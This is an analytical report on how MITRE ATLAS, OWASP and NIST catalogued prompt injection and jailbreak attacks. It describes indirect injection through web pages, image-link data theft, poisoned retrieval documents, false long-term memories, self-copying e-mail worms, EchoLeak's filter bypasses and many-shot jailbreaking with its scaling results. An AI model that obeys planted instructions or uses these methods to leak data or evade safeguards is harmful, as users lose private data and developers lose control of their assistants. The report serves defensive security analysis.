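MITRE's two entries, created on 25 October 2023, were clearer about the victim. In the *Direct* entry, the adversary is a user of the model, who may want to misuse it to generate harmful content. In the *Indirect* entry, the adversary may target "an unwitting user of the system". Both definitions also appear in D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, which links attacks to countermeasures through digital objects such as files and messages. D3FEND lists no such objects for these two techniques yet, so its pages don't lead analysts from either attack to a defence.

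NIST took a less direct route. Its first draft, by Oprea and Vassilev, came out on 8 March 2023, weeks after the Greshake paper. The glossary defines prompt injections as instructions that make a system write "on a topic prohibited by the designers of the system". A chatbot that asks for the user's name is not writing on a prohibited topic, so the definition excludes most of the harms in the table above. The same draft warns that attackers could change the subject of a conversation "for the unsuspecting user" and lead the chatbot to give harmful advice, but its definition does not mention harm to users.

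NIST's final edition of 4 January 2024 includes the Einstein demonstration, according to SC Media's *4 key takeaways from NIST's new guide on AI cyber threats*. It grouped both forms of prompt injection under "abuse", a category that press accounts explained differently. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Fortifies Chatbots and Self-Driving Cars Against Digital Threats* described it as feeding a system incorrect information from a legitimate but compromised source, which fits only the indirect form. SC Media described it as using AI tools to produce malicious content such as phishing e-mails, which fits cases where the user is the attacker.

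NIST's March 2025 edition distinguished direct from indirect prompt injection more clearly. It renamed the direct form "direct prompting attacks" and kept "indirect prompt injection" for the other. It also replaced "abuse" with "misuse enablement", meaning that an attacker gets around the restrictions a system's owner has placed on its output. The section on indirect injection sorts harms by whether the victim loses availability, integrity or privacy. Another section covers the security of agents. The 2024 edition had the right heading, but analysts had to work out from the text which "abuse" attacks came from a hostile user.

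### Did the second attack really enter faster?

The lags for direct injection below are counted from the preprint of 5 September 2022. For indirect injection, the table gives a range, with the shortest lag counted from the last day of February 2023 and the longest from the first.

| Catalogue event | Date | Direct (days) | Indirect (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP draft 0.5 | 1 July 2023 | 299 | 123–150 |
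| OWASP version 1.0 | 1 August 2023 | 330 | 154–181 |
| ATLAS, creation date | 25 October 2023 | 415 | 239–266 |
| NIST final edition | 4 January 2024 | 486 | 310–337 |

In every row, the lag is 149 to 176 days shorter for the indirect form, because it was discovered that much later and each maintainer entered both forms on the same day. The table therefore cannot show whether any maintainer processed the indirect form more quickly.

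The lags were probably shorter because the catalogues were being written or revised for language models around the time indirect injection appeared. NIST's draft was open for comment from 8 March to 30 September 2023, and NIST (2023) invited contributions to an up-to-date taxonomy. Indirect injection appeared just in time for that process, and NIST published the final text 96 days after comments closed. OWASP had no existing catalogue for language models to revise. In O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, the project's founder recalls that he began collecting research on the security of language models in spring 2023 and had ChatGPT draft a first top ten from it. Direct and indirect injection were both public by then, so both went into the first published draft.

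ATLAS allows a slightly better test because it published editions throughout this period. Four editions omitted direct injection before October 2023. The April edition also omitted indirect injection, and February's may count as another omission, depending on whether the attack or the edition came first that month. In October, MITRE added both attacks, along with an entry on compromised plugins, which researchers had only begun to demonstrate that spring. Adding three attacks of different ages on the same date is consistent with a single rewrite of the catalogue.

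Indirect injection may also have helped bring about the rewrites. NIST knew of direct injection in March 2023 but gave it only a passing mention and a glossary definition. OWASP's first entry drew its scenarios from hostile pages and documents, and an assistant hijacked to rob its user is a better reason to start a list than a chatbot that produces nonsense. However, MathGPT, one of the incidents behind MITRE's October entries, was a direct injection, and ChatGPT's enormous audience would probably have forced the maintainers to act anyway. Three catalogues with one rewrite each are too few to separate these causes. The rewrites do explain why the dates coincide, and they imply that an attack discovered soon after a rewrite would wait a long time to be listed.

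### A journalist and a hostile web page

Greshake and colleagues described a scenario in which a state tries to identify journalists who work on sensitive subjects, and they acted out part of it with Bing Chat. One of them, playing the user, asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans and then their work. When the user said they were a journalist, it asked which topics they covered and whether they used a pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to a supposed secret community, with a code based on that name. If a real journalist had followed such a link, the attacker could have learned who was reading the page.

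An analyst who assessed that assistant with only direct prompt injection on the checklist would have considered only attacks by a hostile user. The safeguards would have been those in Selvi's survey, which was thorough for December 2022.

| Safeguard | What it checks | Effect in the journalist's case |
|---|---|---|
| Trial run of the input | Whether the user's text hijacks a test prompt | A question about the weather passes |
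| Permitted formats and forbidden words | The user's text | Nothing to block |
| Length limit | The user's text | The question is short, and the planted text is on the page |
| Output checks | Leaked instructions, excessive length | A friendly question about work passes |
| Monitoring of accounts | Users who misbehave | The only account involved is the victim's |

Most of these safeguards sit between the user and the model, but the attack enters through the page and does its damage through the link. Greshake and colleagues found the same gap in Bing Chat, which ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak but followed similar text when it came from a page.

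Developers could also use the older checklist's trial run on web pages, and it would catch some crude attempts. But an analyst who thinks of the user as the attacker has no reason to put it there, and the check would be weak anyway. A web page can't be held to a fixed format or a short length, and Bing Chat obeyed a planted instruction that the researchers had encoded so that it no longer looked like language.

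When the list includes the indirect form, the analyst starts from the loss and asks how the name could leave the conversation. This leads to different safeguards, neither of which depends on recognising the hostile text. The assistant can avoid building links or searches out of what the user has told it, or it can show the user the full address and what it contains before sending anything. The researchers whose abstract Schneier reproduces in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* later organised a risk assessment of Google's Gemini assistants around the indirect form. They started from the e-mails, calendar invitations and shared documents that outsiders can put in front of a user's assistant, and demonstrated 14 attack scenarios.

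## Later forms of indirect injection

The "Indirect" entry that MITRE created on 25 October 2023 covers only a model reading planted text and obeying it. Attackers usually need more, such as a way to get data out of the conversation or to keep their instructions active after it ends. In 2023 and 2024, researchers demonstrated four such methods. An attacker can make the chat program load an image whose address contains the user's data, plant documents in a database that the assistant searches, write instructions into the assistant's long-term memory, or have the planted text copy itself into messages that other assistants read.

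An analyst could have filed nearly all of this under "Indirect" from the day that entry was created, but MITRE's entries for the specific routes have creation dates between 12 March and 30 September 2025.

### Data theft through an image link

Many chat programs let a model format its answers in markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and pictures. The attack misuses the pictures.

1. The assistant reads text that an attacker has planted.
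2. That text directs the model to include an image in its answer. The image's address points to the attacker's server and has part of the conversation written into it.
3. The chat program requests the image as soon as it displays the answer.
4. The request delivers the conversation to the attacker. The image can be a single transparent pixel, so the user sees nothing and clicks nothing.

In *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, Samoilenko demonstrated an attack that the victim unknowingly helps carry out. A script on his web page added hidden instructions to whatever a visitor copied, and the visitor then pasted the text into ChatGPT. His server received code that the user had asked ChatGPT to fix and, in another test, each question the user typed afterwards. Samoilenko gave no success rate and warned that his prompts might occasionally stop working, because ChatGPT's answers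 vary. He found questions and code easy to extract, but passwords and access keys very difficult.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who publishes as Embrace The Red, found the same flaw independently. In *ChatGPT Plugins* he dates Samoilenko's discovery to the end of March 2023 and his own to a few days later. Willison (2023) linked to Samoilenko's write-up on 14 April, so the first public demonstration took place no later than that date. Rehberger also removed the need for pasting by putting the instructions on a web page and having ChatGPT fetch it through a plugin, an add-on that gives the model access to an outside service.

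He informed OpenAI on 9 April, and it replied that displaying images was a feature and that it planned no change. Microsoft heard about the same flaw in Bing Chat on 8 April and had fixed it by 15 June, according to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*. The fix included a rule that let the browser load images only from a few trusted addresses. OpenAI first acted in December 2023, when it added a check on each image's address before ChatGPT displayed the image. Willison found this a bit weird, since OpenAI could have blocked all external images.

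Other developers kept making the same mistake. By 16 June 2024, Willison (2024) had listed ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q, Google's NotebookLM and GitHub Copilot Chat as examples. MITRE created its entry, "LLM Response Rendering", on 15 April 2025, two years and a day after Willison linked to Samoilenko.

It is hard to say how much an earlier entry would have helped. OpenAI knew about the flaw from April 2023 and still released macOS and Android apps with it in 2024. Google had already restricted the addresses from which Bard could load images, but Rehberger got around this by running his receiving script on one of Google's own services. An entry would have been more useful to a developer who had never heard of the problem, but the published record doesn't show which of these companies were in that position.

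### Poisoned documents in a retrieval database

Companies often want an assistant to answer from their own documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software cuts the documents into passages and stores each one with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's and pastes them into the prompt. An attacker can exploit this process.

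1. The attacker gets a document into the collection, for example by sending an e-mail that the software indexes automatically.
2. The attacker has worded it to resemble a question that users are likely to ask.
3. Days or months later, somebody asks that question and the software retrieves the passage.
4. The model repeats what the passage claims or follows the instructions in it. To the user, the answer seems to come from the company's own files.

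Greshake and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that attackers could reach assistants by poisoning a private document collection. Zou, Geng and colleagues tested the idea in *PoisonedRAG*, a preprint of 12 February 2024. They chose a set of questions and a wrong answer to each, then added five texts per question to databases of millions of passages. The models gave the chosen wrong answer about 90% of the time.

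Those passages could state the false answer, without any instructions, in words close enough to the question for the software to retrieve them. The umbrella entry does not cover this, because MITRE defines indirect injection as the planting of malicious prompts, and a false statement is not a prompt. ATLAS also had an entry on poisoned training data, but an analyst who followed it would have inspected the training data, which an attacker who plants a document in a database never touches.

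In August 2024 researchers at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, used the route against Microsoft 365 Copilot, which indexed every e-mail a user received, including unopened ones. MITRE describes the exercise in a case study called "Financial Transaction Hijacking with M365 Copilot as an Insider". The researchers probed a separate copy of the assistant to learn how it marked off retrieved documents and what its search function was called. They then sent an e-mail containing a supplier's name, the researchers' own bank details and instructions hidden from the recipient.

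When the user asked for the supplier's bank details, Copilot retrieved the e-mail, ignored other sources and gave the researchers' account number, citing a legitimate-looking file. No money was transferred, and the researchers did not test how many employees would have made the payment. Microsoft said it was investigating the reports and improving its protections.

MITRE divides the attack into 14 steps and links each to a technique. Ten of the steps link to technique entries created in 2025. An analyst using the October 2023 edition could have recorded that an e-mail might hijack Copilot, that the hijacked assistant might misuse a plugin and that someone might lose money. But that edition had no entries for how the e-mail got into the index, how it matched a predictable question or how a false reference made the answer believable.

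Most of those techniques came from Zenity. The company launched an open-source catalogue, the GenAI Attacks Matrix, in October 2024. MITRE later adopted eight techniques and four sub-techniques from it, according to Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS*. One of them, "RAG Poisoning", has a creation date of 12 March 2025.

OWASP covered retrieval poisoning about four months earlier. The 2025 edition of its list, published in November 2024, ranked a new risk called "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" eighth. The entry covers poisoned documents, leaks between users who share a database, and the reconstruction of private text from its embeddings. Because OWASP organized the entry around a component rather than an attack, an analyst whose assistant has such a database will find it quickly, but it still groups retrieval poisoning with other risks.

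### Instructions in long-term memory

In February 2024, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a long-term memory, which was on by default. The assistant can save facts about the user, such as a name or a preference, and the software adds them to the prompt in later conversations. If an attacker gets the model to save something, the software adds that to later prompts too.

Rehberger tried three ways of getting such text into ChatGPT, which he describes in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*.

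| Where he planted the text | Result |
|---|---|
| A Google document that the user referred to | ChatGPT saved every item on his list and used them in a new conversation |
| An uploaded image | ChatGPT saved the planted memories |
| A web page | ChatGPT refused at first; two workarounds succeeded some of the time |

He could create dozens of false memories at once, and an injection could also delete all existing ones. ChatGPT displayed a small notice whenever it changed its memory, so an attentive user could have noticed the change. OpenAI closed his report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability, which he disputed.

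MITRE dates the ChatGPT memory case to February 2024, the month the feature appeared. May is the better date, because both Learn Prompting's *Hacking ChatGPT's Memory System using Prompt Injection* and Rehberger's own timeline date the discovery to then. MITRE dates the Bard case to 23 November 2023, but Willison's *Hacking Google Bard* had already linked to the published account on 4 November. The dates on ATLAS case studies therefore do not reliably show when an attack became public.

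By May 2023, Greshake and colleagues had already published an attack that re-infected a mock application through its stored notes. This counts as a demonstration because the application ran on GPT-4, a real model. Rehberger's contribution was to show the attack on a product with a very large number of users.

He then combined it with the image link. In Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a web page makes the ChatGPT app for macOS save an instruction to attach an invisible image to all its answers. The app then sends the attacker everything the user types and every reply, in that conversation and all later ones. Rehberger reported this in June 2024, and OpenAI fixed it in September.

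Researchers also found ways around safeguards that separate the assistant's memory from untrusted text. ChatGPT read web pages through another model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's memories. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how a planted page could make SearchGPT print instructions that ChatGPT then followed, which let an attacker add or steal memories. Google's Gemini generally refused to use certain sensitive tools while processing untrusted data. In early 2024, Rehberger found that an attacker could delay instructions until the user's next message, when the restriction no longer applied, and he later used this method to write to Gemini's memory.

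### Prompts that copy themselves

When an assistant both reads and writes e-mail, its output can become another assistant's input. An attacker sends a message with instructions to reproduce the whole message in any reply, along with some of the user's personal data. The victim's assistant drafts a reply that contains the hostile text. If the recipient also uses an assistant, that assistant repeats the process. A program that spreads like this is called a worm.

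Greshake and colleagues had shown a form of this attack with their mock e-mail assistant by May 2023, but it became much better known through Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), whose *Here Comes The AI Worm* appeared on 5 March 2024. They called their worm Morris II, after a program that spread across the early internet in 1988.

Researchers built an assistant that stored incoming e-mails in a retrieval database and consulted them when drafting replies. A hostile message stayed in the database until a later, unrelated e-mail caused the assistant to retrieve it. The assistant then copied the message into its reply and added e-mail addresses and phone numbers. The researchers tested this only on their own system. The message can spread only if assistants send replies without a human reading them first, or if people don't look closely at what they are sending.

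MITRE's entry for "LLM Prompt Self-Replication" has a creation date of 12 March 2025, but it may be older. Its serial number, AML.T0061, falls between those of the two hallucination techniques that Colter and colleagues announced in September 2024, and all three entries share a creation date. MITRE could therefore have published it in the October 2024 edition, about five months before that date.

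### How long each form waited

In the table below, each lag ends on the ATLAS creation date. "Indirect" is the umbrella entry. Two forms have two rows each because researchers tried them on a mock application long before the better-known demonstration.

| Attack | Public demonstration | Umbrella lag (days) | Named entry | Named lag (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image link | By 14 April 2023 | 194 | 15 April 2025 | 732 |
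| Retrieval poisoning | 12 February 2024 | −110 | 12 March 2025 | 394 |
| Memory, mock application | By 5 May 2023 | 173 | 30 September 2025 | 879 |
| Memory, ChatGPT | May 2024 | −189 to −219 | 30 September 2025 | 487–517 |
| Self-copying, mock application | By 5 May 2023 | 173 | 12 March 2025 | 677 |
| Self-copying, Morris II | 5 March 2024 | −132 | 12 March 2025 | 372 |

The umbrella lag for retrieval poisoning applies only to planted documents that contain instructions. If the October 2024 edition included self-replication, the named lag falls to about seven months for Morris II and about 17 months for the mock application.

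Every named lag in the table exceeds a year, while the umbrella entry came within about six months of each demonstration or before it.

### EchoLeak, June 2025

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot is a fairly demanding test of the catalogues, because an attacker had to combine several of these routes. The security start-up Aim Security published an account of the flaw, which it called EchoLeak, on 11 June 2025. An outsider could send an e-mail, and when the recipient later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the e-mail together with confidential documents and produced an image link that leaked some of the confidential text. The user didn't have to open the e-mail or click anything.

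The researchers got past several of Microsoft's defences. They worded the e-mail as if for a human reader, so the injection filter did not catch it. Copilot removed suspicious links but missed one written in a less common markdown form. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but these included some Microsoft services that would forward a request to an outside server. Rehberger had exploited the same kind of gap in Bard in 2023. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

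| Step in EchoLeak | Closest ATLAS entry | Creation date |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker words the e-mail to match likely questions | Retrieval Content Crafting | 12 March 2025 |
| The e-mail enters Copilot's index | RAG Poisoning | 12 March 2025 |
| Copilot obeys the e-mail | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | 25 October 2023 |
| An image request carries the data out | LLM Response Rendering | 15 April 2025 |
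| An approved address relays the request | Serverless (in part) | 15 April 2025 |
| The attacker uses e-mail as the way in | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | 29 October 2025 |

By the date of publication, ATLAS had entries for most of the steps, though some were only two months old. But Aim had reported the flaw to Microsoft in January, when the current edition of ATLAS, from October 2024, had neither "RAG Poisoning" nor "LLM Response Rendering". An analyst who checked Copilot against ATLAS that winter would have found little besides "Indirect" that described this attack. OWASP's 2025 edition was already out, with an entry on vector databases and a prompt injection scenario in which a hostile page makes a model insert an image link that leaks the conversation.

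ATLAS also had no entry for the method Aim used to get past the injection filter. "LLM Prompt Obfuscation", created in March 2025, concerns hiding text from people, for example by making it very small. The EchoLeak e-mail instead worked because its wording looked harmless to the filter.

### Whether the parent entry was enough

A maintainer could reasonably have added no entries after "Indirect". All four attacks can begin with a model obeying text that it should only have read. If developers could prevent that, the image link, the poisoned memory and the worm would stop working, and retrieval poisoning could only plant false statements. A short catalogue is also easier to use than one that breaks a single fraudulent e-mail into 14 steps.

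Greshake and colleagues also chose broad categories, classifying attacks by threat rather than technique so that their scheme would still apply as techniques and models improved. Their 2023 paper already listed theft of chat sessions, worms that spread by e-mail and injections that persist in memory, so an analyst who had read it alongside the parent entry would have had warning of most of the later forms.

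No developer can yet reliably prevent indirect injection, so developers rely on limiting what a hijacked model can do, and the limits needed differ for each route. Restricting the addresses from which images can load doesn't protect against a poisoned database, for example, and asking the user to confirm each new memory doesn't stop an e-mail assistant from copying a worm into its replies.

In September 2024, OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT macOS app by closing the image route, which stopped the app from sending conversations to the attacker's server. According to Embrace The Red, web pages and documents could still write arbitrary content into ChatGPT's memory. An analyst who had recorded the whole attack as one case of indirect injection might have marked it as resolved even though the memory injection still worked.

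Zenity Labs argues more generally that breaking an attack into steps shows which controls each step needs. Zenity has a commercial interest in long lists of agent attacks and wrote many of the entries it was defending, but the macOS case and the structure of ATLAS both support its argument. MITRE places "Indirect" under the tactic Execution, "LLM Response Rendering" under Exfiltration, and the entries for poisoned databases, memories and self-copying prompts under Persistence. An analyst who works through the tactics in order and asks how an attacker could remain in an assistant would not have found "Indirect" under Persistence.

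If a catalogue lists each route separately, an analyst may tick one off once it has a safeguard, even if data can still leak. Bard and Copilot both restricted image addresses, and both still leaked data. Embrace The Red notes that OpenAI's check on image addresses also let some information through. A good entry for the image link would describe the underlying weakness, which is that the chat program contacts an outside server without the user asking it to. It would present the list of approved addresses as one partial remedy.

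The parent entry could also have covered more of this. OWASP's general entry on prompt injection includes a scenario about the image link, which described the route about five months before MITRE created a separate entry. But analysts have to read the scenarios to find it, because the entry's heading is only "Prompt Injection".

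## Many-shot jailbreaking, 2024 to 2026

MITRE has not created a separate entry for many-shot jailbreaking, although it eventually did for the image link, the poisoned database, the altered memory and the self-copying prompt. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced the attack on 2 April 2024. ATLAS already had a broad entry, "LLM Jailbreak", with a creation date of 25 October 2023, so the umbrella lag is minus 160 days.

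By that measure, the catalogue entry came before the research. But the entry did not explain what makes this attack unusual, which is that it works better as models accept longer prompts.

### How a long run of examples erodes refusals

Language models pick up patterns from their prompts without being retrained. If a prompt contains several questions answered in a certain style, the model tends to answer the next question in that style too. Researchers call this in-context learning and call each example a "shot". Developers often use it, for instance by showing a model a few sorted customer complaints and having it sort the next one.

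Many-shot jailbreaking misuses a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. The attacker writes a fake conversation in which an assistant complies with one harmful request after another, then adds the real request at the end. With a handful of examples, a safety-trained model usually still refuses. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that as the number of examples grows very large, the model becomes more and more likely to continue the pattern and answer.

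Other researchers had described short versions of the attack in 2023, under names such as "in-context attack" and "few-shot hacking". In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, the paper behind the announcement, Anil, Durmus and colleagues treat the long version as a separate problem because standard safety training stopped the short version but failed against the long one. That is a good reason to date the attack class from April 2024. Counting the short versions would move the start to 2023, and the umbrella entry might then have come after the attack.

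Anthropic briefed other developers in confidence before it published the attack. One of its stated reasons for publishing was that others would probably soon discover such a simple attack themselves, given the attention that long context windows were getting.

### What the experiments found

Anil and colleagues attacked Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, but ran most experiments only on Claude 2.0. They tested the attack with requests for help with things like weapons and disinformation, yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, and harmless questions that they tried to make the model answer with insults.

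On the harmful requests, five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256, the largest number tested, worked consistently. The longest prompts were nearly 70,000 tokens long, and the success rate had not levelled off at that length. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all five models.

A success rate is a blunt measure when an attack almost never works, so the researchers also measured how probable the model considered a harmful answer. This let them see an attack gaining strength before it produced any harmful text. The results followed a power law:

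−E[log P(harmful response | n examples)] = C · n^(−α) + K

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of examples in the prompt |
| P | Probability that the model gives a particular harmful response |
| E | Average over many requests |
| C | How strongly the model resists when there are few examples |
| α | How quickly additional examples take effect |
| K | The level that the left-hand side approaches, however many examples there are |

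The left-hand side falls as a harmful answer becomes more likely. If α were 0.5 and K were zero (illustrative values, not the paper's), quadrupling the number of examples would halve the left-hand side. If safety training then doubled C, the attacker would need four times as many examples to make a harmful answer as likely as before, and the attack would still work if the prompt had room for them.

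In-context learning on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, also followed power laws. This suggests that the attack shares a mechanism with ordinary in-context learning. If so, developers may struggle to remove the attack without damaging the useful ability. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models needed fewer examples, which is similar to Perez and Ribeiro's result for prompt injection.

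Other results matter for filtering out such prompts. Examples unrelated to the subject of the final request still worked if they were varied, but failed if they all came from a single unrelated subject. Changing the layout of the invented conversation changed C but hardly affected α, so a filter that looks for one layout would not stop a determined attacker. Adding another known jailbreak reduced the number of examples needed.

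A separate group within the team repeated the test with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of jailbreak tests, and found that the attack beat the other techniques, sometimes by a wide margin. This makes a coding error a less likely explanation for the original result, but the same team ran both tests, and both used Claude 2.0.

### Defences

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Shorter context window | Prevents the attack if the window is short enough, but makes the model less useful |
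| More of the standard safety training | C rose, α did not fall |
| Fine-tuning (further training) on harmless replies to attacks of up to 10 examples | C rose, α barely changed in tests with up to 30 examples |
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) that included attacks of up to 10 examples | C rose, α did not change |
| Refusal examples placed before the user's prompt | Success of a 205-example attack fell from 61% to 54% |
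| Warnings placed before and after the user's prompt | Success of the same attack fell from 61% to 2% |

The training methods all raised the number of examples an attacker needs without changing how quickly the model learns from them. Anthropic wrote that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak". A delay may be enough for a model with a modest context window, because the attacker runs out of room for more examples. Anil and colleagues concluded that a lasting remedy would have to lower α or raise K, but their training did neither significantly.

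The warnings did far better, but the 2% figure covers only one category of request, deception, and the researchers left it to later work to measure how much the warnings interfere with ordinary use. A short context window is also an imperfect defence. Llama 2 could take only 4,096 tokens, but the attack still worked on the personality questions, where each example is brief.

### Do newer models resist it?

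There is little evidence, and most of it concerns older models. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model that Meta released some months after Anthropic's announcement. The paper treats the weakness as common to large models with long context windows, because it had appeared in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta despite differences in training and prompt format.

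Researchers were still proposing defences in May 2026. According to *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026), earlier studies had established the vulnerability without explaining why a long run of harmful examples makes a model comply. The paper's explanation is that each harmful example pulls the model a little further from its safety training, based on the theory that examples in a prompt affect a model much as further training would. Its proposed defence, SafeEnd, is one fixed safety example that a developer can use without retraining the model or having access to its parameters. Anil and colleagues had found that refusal examples helped little, so SafeEnd needs independent testing.

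Broader tests suggest that some 2026 models have become hard to jailbreak by known methods. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, jailbreaks raised the average rate of unsafe answers across all models and attacks from 11.08% to 18.65%. Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers with jailbreaks than without them, perhaps because a prompt that resembles a known jailbreak makes a refusal more likely. The average increase was about 21 percentage points for a small group of systems that the benchmark labels "Accessible".

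The overall increase of 7.57 points is well below the 19.8 points of the earlier version 0.5. The two versions used different models, prompts, attacks and evaluators, so the lower figure is not evidence of progress. An average over many attacks also doesn't show how any of these models would respond to several hundred examples in one prompt.

### What the catalogues list

Each of the three catalogues has had at least one new edition since April 2024, but none has a named entry for many-shot jailbreaking.

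| Edition | Time since the announcement | Named entry | Closest heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP 2025 (November 2024) | 7 months | None | Prompt Injection |
| NIST (March 2025) | About a year | None | Direct Prompting Attacks |
| ATLAS (July 2026) | 28 months | None | LLM Jailbreak |
| OWASP 2026 (August 2026) | 28 months | None | Prompt Injection |

The current "LLM Jailbreak" entry in MITRE ATLAS covers any way of getting a model to override its safety behaviour and produce what it should withhold, so many-shot jailbreaking plainly fits. MITRE then lists nine common strategies, including role-play, fictional framing, encoded text and "Crescendo", in which the attacker begins with innocent questions and escalates over several messages. A long run of examples is not on the list, which MITRE says is not exhaustive, and the paper by Anil and colleagues is not among the entry's 14 references.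 The omission is not a matter of age. One of the references dates from January 2026, so MITRE must have revised the text at least 21 months after the announcement. (The entry's modification date, 27 May 2026, is little help, because most of the file has the same one.)

Crescendo is a useful comparison because its paper came out in the same month as Anthropic's. It has its own paragraph in the March 2025 taxonomy (NIST, 2025), which divides direct prompting techniques into optimisation by computer, manual methods, and automated testing in which one model searches for prompts that break another. Many-shot jailbreaking isn't listed among these techniques. The nearest heading is "mismatched generalization", for inputs that a model can understand but that lie outside its safety training. A prompt of 70,000 tokens could well be such an input, but NIST's examples are encodings, altered words and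 translations, so an analyst would have to make the connection alone.

Ease of access may explain why Crescendo was catalogued and many-shot jailbreaking was not. Anyone with a chat window can try Crescendo. The basic many-shot attack needs an API, the interface through which programs send text to a model, because ChatGPT and Claude's website don't let users insert made-up assistant replies. The results with altered layouts suggest that this obstacle may be smaller than it looks.

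OWASP's lists have no heading for jailbreaks. OWASP treats jailbreaking as a special case of prompt injection, according to a note listing the ten risks of the 2025 edition in the vulnerability database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the ten risks for 2026, and prompt injection is again the only one that fits jailbreaking. According to the security company Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP widened that entry to cover attacks that cross between media such as text and images, instructions that persist in memory, and the damage a hijacked agent can do. Longer prompts are not among these additions. OWASP's example scenarios may still mention many-shot jailbreaking in passing, which a list of headings would not show.

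None of the three catalogues had named the attack by the end of July 2026, about 850 days after its publication, so its lag cannot yet be measured.

### An upgrade that no catalogue would flag

According to Anthropic, context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to 1,000,000 or more in some models by April 2024. If the longest prompts in the experiments contained 256 examples, each example took about 270 tokens, and a 4,000-token window could have held about 15 examples.

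Suppose a company assessed a chatbot in November 2023, while it ran on a model with the smaller context window. The analyst found "LLM Jailbreak" in the new edition of ATLAS, tried some known jailbreaks, which the model refused, and marked the entry as tested. The next summer the company switched to a newer model so that customers could upload long reports, but kept the same developer instructions and filters. An analyst who went back to ATLAS would have found "LLM Jailbreak" already marked as tested and had no reason to test it again, although the chatbot's context window could now hold hundreds of examples. If the newer model was also larger, fewer examples would probably have been enough to jailbreak it.

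Repeating the old tests would not have helped much either, because short tests can miss the vulnerability. Claude 2.0 refused after five examples but complied after 256.

MITRE does warn in another entry, created on 30 September 2025, that planted instructions can persist longer as token limits rise. That entry, "Thread", covers the poisoning of a single conversation. A similar warning under "LLM Jailbreak" would have given the analyst a reason to reopen the assessment.

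### How finely to list jailbreaks

There are good reasons not to give every variant its own entry. *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods*, a diagram by the security vendor CrowdStrike, lists more than 185 techniques for direct and indirect injection. Version 5.0.0 of ATLAS had 112 techniques and sub-techniques for all attacks on AI systems. Importing a list of that size would have made the other entries in ATLAS hard to find.

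Many variants also don't last. MITRE notes in its jailbreak entry that attackers revise their prompts until one succeeds, while developers keep updating their safeguards. A particular role-play prompt might stop working before a catalogue's maintainers had agreed on an ID for it. The differences between variants often don't matter to the defender. If a company checks its chatbot's answers for dangerous content before the user sees them, the check works in much the same way whichever prompt produced the answer. Colter and colleagues treated a whole public repository of jailbreaks, released by an X user called Pliny the Prompter, as illustrating a single ATLAS technique.

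A variant deserves its own description when an analyst who knew only the general entry would run the wrong test or not know when to test again. Most role-play prompts do not meet this standard, because a new persona only changes the wording of a test the analyst already runs. Crescendo meets it, because a filter that inspects each message separately can miss a gradual escalation. Many-shot jailbreaking meets both conditions, because the analyst needs very long test prompts and must repeat the tests whenever the context window grows. It has also proved more durable than a clever phrase, since it worked on models from four companies and still worked after Anthropic trained against it.

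How often criminals use a variant is a weaker criterion, though OWASP may be moving towards it. Invicti reports that OWASP first analysed a body of real incidents for the 2026 edition. Many-shot jailbreaking seems to be known mainly from research, so it would rank low by this criterion. This should not matter for ATLAS, because MITRE accepts techniques that have worked only in a research setting.

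The catalogues could cover many-shot jailbreaking with small additions. MITRE divides "LLM Prompt Injection" into three sub-techniques but has none under "LLM Jailbreak", where it could add one for jailbreaks that teach by example. A tenth item in its list of strategies would work almost as well if it mentioned the context window. OWASP, whose list has only ten places, could add an example scenario. Any such entry should also record which models researchers tested and when. MITRE's maturity grades show how far attackers have taken a technique, but not whether developers have since found a defence, and nobody has published a clear answer on many-shot jailbreaking for the newest models.

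## Attacks through plugins and agent tools, 2023 to 2026

An AI agent can do damage directly because its tools send e-mails, run commands and delete files, whereas a jailbroken chatbot produces text that somebody still has to act on. Attackers can plant text that makes an agent misuse a tool that works as intended. They can also publish a tool containing hostile instructions or code and wait for people to connect it to their agents.

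MITRE created an ATLAS entry for misused tools about five months after a researcher demonstrated an attack through ChatGPT's plugins in May 2023. For poisoned tools, the first entry took about ten months, and one explaining how a tool's description can mislead the model took about sixteen. The delay was shorter in early 2026, when researchers compromised the OpenClaw agent in four different ways within ten days. MITRE published its analysis, including new techniques, 15 days after the first case.

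### How a tool call works

1. The developer's software gives the model a list of tools. For each one, the list has a name, a plain-language description and the details the model must fill in, such as a recipient and a message.
2. The user asks for something.
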